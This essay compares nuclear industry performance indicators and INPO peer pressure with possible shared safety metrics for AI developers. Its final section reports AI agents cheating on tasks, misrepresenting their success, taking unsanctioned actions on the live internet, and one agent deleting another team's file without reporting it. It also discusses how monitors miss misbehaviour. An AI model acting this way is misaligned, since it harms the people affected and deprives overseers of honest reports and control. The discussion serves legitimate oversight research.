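# INPO and WANO nuclear performance indicators as a model for AI safety metrics shared across companies

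## What INPO and WANO measure at nuclear plants

Nuclear power plants in the United States have reported a common set of operating figures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since the 1980s. Plants around the world report similar figures to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). These figures, called performance indicators, include how much electricity a reactor failed to produce, how often it shut down in an emergency and how much radiation its workers absorbed. Every operator calculates them by the same rules so that managers can compare plants.

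American utilities founded INPO in 1979 to evaluate and improve their own plants, after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down that March. WANO followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which "made it clear that an event at one plant impacted every plant", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). In the United States, plants are regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that licenses reactors, publishes most of its indicator results and can order a plant shut. INPO and WANO are not regulators and have no such legal power. They rely on peer review, in which staff from other plants inspect a site and advise its managers. WANO conducts its reviews under strict confidentiality.

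The American system, which Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), now has admirers in AI governance. Several authors propose something like it for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies can calculate the figures in the same way, so that the results are comparable.
2. The figures track the hazard, so that a company with better figures is less likely to have a serious accident.
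3. Comparison changes behaviour, because companies with poor figures work to improve them.
4. AI developers share the conditions that made comparison work among nuclear operators.

The argument needs all four. For the first two, the place to begin is with the nuclear figures themselves.

### How operators calculate the indicators

INPO proposed ten indicators in 1985. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1990 study for the NRC by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, counts four of them as measures of efficiency rather than safety. Much of the list still measures efficiency, and the best-known indicators are ratios of lost electricity to the electricity a plant could have produced.

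The starting point is reference energy generation (REG), the electricity that a unit would produce if it ran at full power for the whole period. From this the operator subtracts planned energy losses (PEL), mostly for refuelling and maintenance, and unplanned energy losses (UEL). Unplanned losses include forced energy losses (FEL), when the unit breaks down or has to cut power while it should be running, and outage extension losses (OEL), when a planned outage overruns. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) use the same three formulas, which appear in the IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* and in data sheets such as the CNSC's *Forced Loss Rate*:

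- Unit capability factor = (REG − PEL − UEL) / REG
- Unplanned capability loss factor = UEL / REG
- Forced loss rate = FEL / (REG − PEL − OEL)

The capability factor is the share of a unit's possible output that it was able to supply. The unplanned capability loss factor is the share lost for unplanned reasons. The forced loss rate has a smaller denominator because it excludes time when the unit was off for planned work or an overrun of that work. It therefore measures reliability during the period when the unit was expected to supply the grid.

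None of the three figures counts losses outside the managers' control, such as limits on the grid. Under the IAEA rule, a loss is unplanned if the operator did not schedule it at least four weeks ahead. A manager who expects a pump to fail can therefore improve the second and third figures, but not the first, by booking the repair five weeks ahead so that the loss counts as planned. The CNSC's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* sheet accordingly requires operators to describe each loss, give its length and cause, and classify it as planned, unplanned or external.

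The best-known safety figure counts scrams. A scram is a rapid emergency shutdown of the reactor, whether an operator or an automatic system triggers it. The formula in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) is:

- Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) / critical hours in the same four quarters

Critical hours are the hours in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that runs about 80% of the time reaches 7,000 critical hours in a year.

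A 1,000-megawatt unit has a reference energy generation of 8,760,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over a year of 8,760 hours. If it loses 600,000 MWh to planned work and 200,000 MWh to unplanned causes, its capability factor is 7,960,000 / 8,760,000, or about 90.9%. Its unplanned capability loss factor is 200,000 / 8,760,000, or about 2.3%. If 150,000 MWh of the unplanned losses come from forced shutdowns and 50,000 from a refuelling outage that overran, the forced loss rate is 150,000 / 8,110,000, or about 1.8%. If all of these losses were full shutdowns, the reactor was shut down for 800 hours and ran for 7,960. One scram in that time gives a rate of 7,000 / 7,960, or about 0.88 scrams per 7,000 hours of operation.

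Now suppose the reactor had the same single scram but ran for only 3,500 critical hours. The rate rises to 2.0 because the reactor tripped once in less than half the running time. The formula divides events by exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have occurred, so that a plant cannot improve its record by staying shut down. Marcus and colleagues counted scrams per quarter, which did not adjust for running time. Older plants had fewer scrams, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because they had more experience or because they ran less.

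Dividing by operating hours can mislead when a reactor has run for only a short time. One scram in 1,000 hours would give a rate of 7.0, which looks alarming but rests on a single event. Under the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters gets no published rate.

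The other INPO indicators need only a line each:

- Safety system performance is the share of units that meet availability goals for three standby systems, which operators need only when something goes wrong.
- Fuel performance is the share of units with no failures in the metal barrier around the fuel.
- Chemistry effectiveness scores how well a plant controls its water chemistry, which affects the long-term decay of materials.
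- Collective radiation exposure reflects how well a plant's practices keep radiation doses down.
- The industrial accident rate counts accidents that cause death, lost time or restricted work, per 200,000 hours worked.

Comparable numbers require a common formula and detailed rules that are kept up to date, as the scram count shows. NEI's guideline was in its seventh revision by 2013. It excludes shutdowns ahead of a tornado and manual scrams that complete a normal shutdown at 35% power or less. It includes a scram during a procedure that often causes one, unless the operator meant it to happen. When an operator and the NRC disagree, a working group from both sides rules on the case, and its answers become part of the guideline. For a related indicator, scrams with complications, the group ruled that a shutdown at the Wolf Creek plant was complicated and one at the Robinson plant was not.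 Operators submit their data every quarter, and NRC inspectors verify them, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators* page.

The industry and its regulator have counted scrams differently. INPO's 1985 definition covered only automatic scrams, to avoid discouraging operators from shutting down a reactor by hand when in doubt. The NRC counts both automatic and manual scrams. Some industry representatives objected that this could make operators hesitate in an emergency, and the NRC tested a replacement for six months. It kept the old count because the new one would probably have missed some scrams, and fixing that would have made the rule more complicated.

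So the first premise holds for reactors, though keeping it true takes a good deal of continuing work. It also helps that the plants all do the same job and that an hour of critical operation means much the same thing at each.

### The trend since 1980 and the ceiling on the index

The American figures have improved greatly. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) puts the median capability factor at 62.7% in 1980 and 91.1% in 2000. Over the same period, the median number of unplanned automatic scrams fell from 7.3 to zero. Total scrams across the industry, including manual ones, fell from more than 250 a year in the 1980s to fewer than 50. INPO reported in 2019 that radiation doses and industrial accident rates were both a seventh of their 1980s level.

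The large gains came after 1985, years after INPO was founded. Marcus and colleagues report from INPO's data that the industry's average on a closely related measure, the equivalent availability factor, stayed between 58% and 61% from 1980 to 1985.

Success on this scale makes an indicator less useful for comparison. Once the median plant has no automatic scrams in a year, at least half the plants tie at zero. The same thing has happened to WANO's composite index, which weights and adds several indicators to give a single score out of 100. INPO has its own version. China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks* reported that 19 units of the China National Nuclear Corporation would probably score 100 for December 2021. The company's 22 qualifying units averaged 99.51, so if the 19 did get full marks, the other three averaged about 96.4. An index like this can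 still identify a plant whose performance drops sharply, but it cannot rank the best plants. Adding the indicators together also lets a good result on electricity output offset a weak one elsewhere.

Most of these figures are lagging indicators, which measure what has already gone wrong. WANO's newer system puts more weight on leading indicators, conditions that tend to come before trouble. The system grew out of complaints from members, reported by NucNet, that the roughly four years between peer reviews of each plant was a long time to wait for feedback. WANO now also collects around 60 indicators from each unit every quarter, covering areas such as engineering, equipment reliability and organisational effectiveness. A typical one is whether the maintenance backlog is growing.

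To build the set, WANO's analysts used machine learning to help them search more than 1,000 peer review reports from 35 years for conditions that had preceded serious performance problems, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the system was in use at more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025. The peer reviews continue, and WANO uses the quarterly results to decide how closely to work with each plant between visits. The method is sensible, but it relies on problems that reviewers noticed and recorded. Outsiders also can do little to check how often its warnings are right, because WANO keeps plant results confidential.

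### Whether the figures track safety

A plant can score well without being safe. The NRC sorts each indicator into coloured bands, from green (normal) through white and yellow to red (an unacceptable loss of safety margin), and inspects a plant more heavily as its colours worsen. For scrams, the thresholds between bands are rates of 3, 6 and 25. The example unit above could scram three times in a year and stay green, and would reach red only at 29 scrams.

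The NRC used risk models to set the yellow and red thresholds for scrams, but it based the green threshold on plants' past performance. Its staff took the worst value each plant had recorded and chose a threshold that about 95% of plants would meet. They then checked a sample of risk models to confirm that a plant at that threshold would have only a slightly higher chance of core damage. A green result therefore means that a plant is not an outlier by late-1990s standards. In the scheme's first year, about three-quarters of plants had only green results from indicators and inspections. According to NEI, every indicator at every operating plant was green by the last quarter of 2019.

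The same NEI report contains the most favourable evidence that better figures mean less danger. Its analysts ran the NRC's risk models for six common types of American reactor twice, changing only the data on how often equipment fails and how often events such as scrams disturb the plant. One run used current data and the other used NRC data from the early 1990s. The modelled frequency of core damage was 2.7 to 6.8 times lower with the current data, which NEI rounds to a factor of 3 to 7. For a common Westinghouse design, the estimate fell from one core damage accident in about 10,000 years of operation to one in about 69,000.

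This supports the second premise because it connects what the indicators count to the accident that everyone fears. But upsets and equipment failures are inputs to the model, so fewer of them must produce a lower estimate. The lower estimate doesn't show whether the model includes the right accidents. The model also assumes, as NEI explains, that the plant complies fully with its regulations. The study's aim was to show the value of concentrating rules and maintenance on the equipment that matters most for risk, so we can't use it to determine how much of the gain came from INPO's comparisons.

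Thirty years earlier, Marcus and colleagues had asked whether the plants that ran best also had the best safety record. They compared two efficiency measures, critical hours and outage rate, with five NRC safety indicators for 1985 to 1987: scrams, significant events, forced outages, safety system actuations and safety system failures. They concluded that efficiency and safety, measured this way, were unrelated, except that safety system failures correlated negatively with critical hours.

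The study is limited because it measures safety by other indicators, accidents being far too rare to analyse, and covers only two years, before most of the improvement. Its result is still compatible with NEI's, because an industry can get better at everything over thirty years while, in any given year, the plants that produce the most electricity are no safer than the rest. A scheme that compares companies depends on differences between plants, and in this study the production figures did not show which plants were safer.

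Zack Pate, INPO's president, warned the NRC in September 1985 that too much stress on a high capacity factor, or on records for continuous running, could push staff into less cautious decisions. He also doubted that reducing scrams to zero was necessarily good, and wanted people to read the indicators as a set and over the long term. One danger is that a plant can run well for months with a fault in a standby safety system, because nobody uses that system until an emergency or a test. INPO added an indicator for the unavailability of safety systems partly to address this. *The Organization and Management of Nuclear Power Plants* (Carroll and Cebon, 1990) reported outside critics' charge that the industry concentrated on indicators that made it look good.

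When the NRC later designed its current indicators, it tested them against 17 reactors that its senior managers had already rated. The indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones, but they distinguished average levels of performance less well. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgements best, and the NRC regards both as leading indicators. Some plants were rated poor because of problems, such as design faults, for which no valid indicator existed. Because the ratings were themselves the NRC's opinion, the test shows agreement between two assessments and provides no direct evidence about accidents.

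Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was one of the plants in the average group. In March 2002 workers there found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the highly pressurised coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years without anyone recognising how severe it was.

The standard indicators probably could not have caught this corrosion. Corrosion of this kind does not reduce electricity output or cause a scram until somebody finds it or the metal fails. The closest NRC indicator covers reactor coolant leaks, but it uses leakage from identified sources and stays green up to half the permitted limit, so a slow leak from an undiscovered crack might not affect it. The risk models would not help either, because they assume a compliant plant, and a plant with this corrosion is not compliant.

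Some of the indicators get worse when a plant looks for damage. A longer outage to clean and inspect the reactor lid lowers the capability factor, and the radiation the workers absorb raises the dose indicator. Marcus and colleagues warned in 1990 that the dose indicator might tempt plants to put off necessary work. The measure creates that incentive whether or not it influenced anyone at Davis-Besse. The NRC accepts that a few serious events will come "with little or no advanced indication of declining performance", so it uses the indicators alongside inspections.

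## How comparison among plants became pressure to improve

The third premise is that comparison changes behaviour, and Rees made the best-known case for it. Rees argued that after Three Mile Island, every American nuclear utility's future depended on the worst operator among them, because another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter NRC rules. INPO used these motives to build a system that Rees called communitarian regulation, in which an industry agrees on standards of conduct and its members press one another to meet them.

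Rees relied on interviews and on internal INPO papers, which INPO did not hand over. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study of worker safety for a federal commission on nuclear fuel, Rees got the papers through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency subject to freedom of information requests. Evidence of this kind can show how the pressure worked and what executives thought of it, but not how much safer the pressure made the plants. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since the beginning, so Rees had no non-members to compare with the members.

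### How INPO presses a weak plant

The pressure begins with on-site evaluations. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people evaluating each plant about every two years. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, mostly for these evaluations. The evaluators study the plant's data, watch the staff at work and test operators in a simulator. They judge the plant against objectives that INPO writes with the industry and that often go beyond the NRC's rules.

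In 1983 INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of each of their plants, which became a rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced. The rating is based on both the visiting team's findings and the judgement of INPO's managers. INPO gives it to the chief executive privately at the end of the visit.

This rating avoids one weakness of the composite index, which is that so many plants now get full marks. INPO has kept raising its standards, and it reports that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 has stayed roughly constant while the plants improved. A plant that doesn't improve will therefore drop in the ratings. But because a 2 in 2007 required better work than a 2 in 1987, the ratings are a poor measure of whether the industry as a whole is getting safer.

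At a closed session of INPO's annual conference, chief executives see a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Stoneturn Consultants, summarising Rees, describe this as "management by embarrassment". Chief executives are a good audience for the ranking because they all understand what a poor result means and would suffer from an accident at someone else's plant. They can also replace a plant manager or pay for overdue repairs, which the engineers who receive an ordinary inspection report usually can't.

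If a company still does not respond, INPO's procedure is for its president to speak to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to buy insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never done this.

Much of the insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, so each utility helps pay for the others' accidents. The utilities have instructed INPO to let NEIL read their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for anything that might affect whether a plant is insurable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge. Neither INPO nor Camacho gives a figure for what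 a bad evaluation costs a plant, so it is unclear whether executives fear the premium more than the ranking.

The NRC provides a regulatory backstop. INPO encourages plants to show their evaluations to NRC staff, and if INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, INPO must make sure the NRC receives the report.

### Why the ratings stay private

INPO and its members agree not to share evaluation reports outside the company concerned, apart from arrangements such as the one with NEIL. INPO argues that its experts and the plant's staff will speak freely only in private. A shift supervisor who knows that people skip a procedure is more likely to tell a visitor from another plant if the admission will not turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO defended this confidentiality in nine years of litigation with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, which ended in its favour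 in 1993.

Some of the pressure for openness came from inside the industry. In 1985 the Sillin Report, which the utilities had commissioned from a group of industry leaders, recommended that INPO name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The utilities accepted every recommendation except this one. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, proposed naming chronic poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance. Stoneturn Consultants ask why the public should not see reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read, and suggest that the utilities publish INPO's findings themselves. They cite the Columbia Generating Station, which had received a low rating and where this had recently happened.

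The case for secrecy is strong for interview notes but weaker for a single grade, which does not reveal what any individual admitted. Publishing grades would still have a drawback, because managers would fight harder over each one and might prepare their staff for the visit. But under the present system, people who live near a plant cannot act on a bad rating because they never learn of it. Residents around Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, were in that position for more than a year.

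### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO used nearly all of its methods on Peach Bottom's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a twelve-page letter to the company's directors in January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's evaluators found declining performance in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected headquarters to overrule them if they tried to enforce high standards. A year later INPO rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO sent a special letter after the company's managers became defensive at the meeting to discuss the results. In April 1986 INPO sent another team, and Pate met privately with the company's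 top two executives about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the reactor's power.

The regulator was also worried. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations arising from numerous operator errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive. INPO evaluated the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised its rating to 4.

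On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had reportedly been sleeping on shift. The information came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired a few months earlier to make the control room more professional. They complained to the utility's managers without success, then went to the NRC. When the utility investigated, it heard allegations that essentially every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time. Witnesses described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Another witness described operators laughing as they ejected a quality inspector.

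The company removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs but left headquarters alone. Pate thought it had misdiagnosed the problem. In August 1987 he told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its effects would not last because the company had not changed how it managed nuclear plants. INPO gave the plant another 5 after an evaluation in September. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO read the papers from its investigation until Pate insisted.

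In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable and that the same managers, in new positions, were unlikely to do better. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the utilities that owned shares in the plant and the NRC's chairman. In a note forwarding the letter, Austin accepted management's responsibility but said the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group TMIA, which also records a reported loss of $58 million from the shutdown.

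INPO first warned the chief executive more than two years before the plant shut down, and it correctly blamed the culture that headquarters had allowed to develop. The company responded to INPO's warnings with two improvement programmes and a reorganisation, but the culture did not change. The insurer NEIL had required access to INPO's evaluations since 1984, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL, and no approach by INPO to the board until after the plant had closed.

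The expense of the shutdown gave the directors a reason to listen to INPO. INPO could then tell them that they needed different executives, which a regulator would find awkward to order. Peer pressure therefore had an effect at Peach Bottom, but only after the NRC had made it expensive to ignore. This case suggests that a ranking can influence managers who care what their peers think, but an industry body without a regulator's backing may have little influence on those who don't.

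The case does not show that the NRC, the regulator, saw the plant's problems more clearly than INPO did. The NRC had criticised and fined the company but let the plant keep running, and INPO had raised the plant's rating less than six months before the shutdown. Both depended in the end on contractors in the control room who were willing to report what they saw.

### Whether INPO caused the improvement

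Peach Bottom is one plant, but the whole industry improved. The cause of that wider improvement is hard to identify because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and many plants later had to compete on price. Like Rees, researchers also have no non-members to compare with members.

Khan's 1998 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, used a computer simulation instead. Khan modelled how information flows between INPO and the industry, and connected this to an existing model of a nuclear utility to show how the utility learns from INPO. This appears to be the 1998 research that Camacho describes, in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model can show that the explanation is internally consistent, but its result depends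 on how much learning the modeller assumes, so it is weak evidence of how much INPO achieved in practice.

The evidence on competition is better. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed at those that stayed under price regulation, a method known as difference-in-differences. Anything that affects all plants equally, such as a new NRC rule, cancels out.

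The reactors that changed hands did somewhat better. They had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received lower radiation doses. Their output also rose, by 10 percentage points in a study that Hausman cites. She thinks they did better because a plant selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it stops, so its owners maintain it better. She adds that this effect depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and that the estimates are noisy because safety incidents are rare.

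The finding may not be reliable. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned scrams and corrected what they regarded as problems with the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

Competition does not explain most of the industry's progress. The median sale was in 2001, after most of the rise in capability factors. Some managers may have prepared for competition, but the gains of the late 1980s came too early for that to explain them. The main remaining candidates are INPO, the NRC and experience. Hausman's comparison cannot separate their effects because all three applied to both groups of reactors.

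### Peer pressure without sanctions in the chemical industry

Another way to judge INPO is to compare it with the American chemical industry, which tried something similar with weaker backing. Chemical companies faced their own version of the hostage problem after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices, and made participation a condition of membership.

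The association also relied on embarrassment, including at meetings where executives could see which companies were lagging. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association required no outside check. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Most companies were not members of the program, so King and Lenox had a comparison group, which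 nuclear researchers lack.

Companies in the programme started out polluting more than similar companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though this second test has limited power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed signs that membership helped. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years, so a trade association could have pointed to impressive progress that it hadn't caused. INPO's charts could likewise show progress that INPO didn't cause.

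King and Lenox suggest that INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not because the NRC could punish companies that failed to cooperate. They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Their explanation fits Peach Bottom, but their data can't establish it. INPO also inspected its members, which Responsible Care did not, and it dealt with far fewer companies, which competed less with one another. Any of these differences might have mattered. Responsible Care does show, however, that a shared reputation and some private embarrassment are not enough by themselves.

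### The reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO now has to persuade companies that did not experience Three Mile Island. Dozens of companies and other bodies want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and many began as technology start-ups. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's supplier programme. The supplier programme is mainly for sharing experience and requires less commitment than full membership, which includes plant ratings.

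Jeff Place, an INPO executive, argued for joining on grounds similar to Rees's, that an accident at one company puts the whole industry at risk. He also said that joining saves money, because companies that learn from one another have fewer scrams, and recovering from even a simple one costs a plant roughly $10 million.

Of the eight companies, Oklo hoped to join INPO within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in its programmes, and the other four did not answer the question. An adviser to Aalo said that INPO's model needed careful adaptation to small reactors, and that it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee them. This is a fair point, because INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, as Place acknowledged. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, explained the hesitation differently.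 He said that newcomers want to make money and tend to see INPO as red tape because they have never seen it improve a plant's reliability.

Nine companies are a small sample, and most developers have yet to build anything. INPO's supplier programme included 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Insurers may also push the start-ups towards INPO once they have reactors to insure. Still, the low number suggests that a common danger does not automatically make companies feel that they depend on one another's safety. The utilities founded INPO months after an accident had shown them what they could lose.

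The outside pressure may also be weakening. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but a company can decline them.

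## Which safety measures AI developers could compare

AI developers would need safety figures that mean the same thing at every company before they could embarrass one another over a poor record. They would also need some reason to think that a company with better figures is safer. Both requirements are harder to meet for AI than for nuclear reactors.

### What an indicator needs

The scram rate works because it combines a countable event, a measure of exposure, one rule for every operator and a way to check the count.

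Deciding whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has misbehaved takes more judgement than deciding whether a reactor has shut down. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI has another AI model read the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

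Auditors who use different rules can get very different results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits cited in the paper found much less. One reported cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and another, by NIST, the American standards institute, found it in 0.3% of all logs. NIST warns that its figures include only what its review tool detected. Some of the gap probably reflects different models and tasks, but the choice of denominator also matters. In the 2026 audit, models passed 41.5% of the time and passed honestly 26.1% of the time, so a company with these results could truthfully report cheating in either 37% of passes or about 15% of all runs.

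Exposure is also hard to measure, because agent runs vary in length, unlike hours of reactor operation. Suppose company A's agents complete 2 million runs of three minutes each, company B's complete 500,000 runs of an hour each, and each company records four unauthorised actions. A has 2 per million runs and B has 8, so A looks four times safer. But A's agents worked for 100,000 hours and B's for 500,000, so per hour B looks five times safer. Developers would have to agree on a unit of exposure before they could meaningfully rank companies.

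A count of incidents that ignores how much each model is used is worse still, because a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it behaves better. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, for example, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a rate instead, finding that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

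Someone outside the company must also be able to check its incident count. NRC inspectors verify a plant's scram count, but AI companies hold their own logs, and a company that searches them less thoroughly will report fewer incidents.

### Five candidate indicators

The five indicators in this table illustrate how developers could adapt the nuclear pattern. The indicator for overdue fixes is based on WANO's measure of the maintenance backlog.

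| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per million agent runs | Confirmed actions that neither the user nor the company had permitted | Agent runs, in millions | Lagging | A company that looks harder finds more |
| Share of training and internal agent runs monitored | Runs that a monitor reviewed | All training and internal agent runs | Leading | Coverage does not reveal how much the monitor misses |
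| Average time to contain a serious incident | Total hours from detection to containment | Number of serious incidents | Lagging | The clock starts only when somebody notices |
| Share of deployed models with completed pre-release tests | Models that finished the required tests before release | All deployed models, including those in internal use | Leading | Every company could soon reach 100% |
| Share of safety fixes overdue | Fixes unfinished at their deadline | All fixes due in the quarter | Leading | Companies can set later deadlines |

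An accident during AISI's testing provides figures for two of these measures. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times on several models in 2026. In 10 of the runs (8.2%, or about 82,000 per million), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. This rate is not comparable with one from ordinary commercial use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

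AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which would be an impressive containment time if the agents had not already been active for a while. A better rule would measure containment time from the first unauthorised action, if investigators can find it in the logs afterwards.

The leading indicators are easier to calculate and easier to satisfy. Once every company tests every model before release, that indicator will stop distinguishing between them, as WANO's index has stopped distinguishing between the best plants. A company could also monitor all its runs with a monitor that catches very little. Alongside the share of runs monitored, companies would therefore also need to report the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor detects. AISI estimates this for its own monitor by running it on examples of cheating that people have already identified.

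Published proposals tend to be more general. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that companies' safety policies differ too much for outsiders to compare them. Pistillo wants standards bodies to define "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could begin the work. Measures of these capabilities would be leading indicators of how much harm a model could do, while the five measures in the table concern how well a company controls its models. A ranking would need both, since a weak model that often misbehaves may be less dangerous than a strong one that rarely does.

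### The comparisons that outsiders publish

In the best-known public comparisons of AI companies, outsiders test the models or read what the companies publish, whereas plant operators report their own figures to INPO.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, comes closest to an operating statistic. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case Faisal describes, an agent was assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

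Gray Swan writes the scenarios and applies the same rule to every model, so its results are probably more comparable than companies' own reports would be. But its results compare models, whereas INPO compares plants and the people who run them. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so Google's record looks decent or very poor depending on which model is counted. A figure for the whole company would have to weight each model by how much people use it.

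The estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not to distinguish it from Gemini 4 Neon with much confidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management group SaferAI, graded 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores measure the content of the policies, not the companies' behaviour. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could raise their scores a great deal by copying one another.

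Their criteria draw on nuclear power and aviation, and include key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a policy should require a control indicator to reach one too, and the company should pause if the control threshold can't be met. For example, a company might promise to monitor at least 99% of its internal agent runs once a model can do a skilled hacker's day of work unaided.

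Companies did poorly on the risk analysis and evaluation part of the assessment. The median score was 17%, and a company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge their risks relative to competitors' risks, which could let standards fall across the industry. Ranking companies has the same weakness, because one will always come first even if all of them are unsafe.

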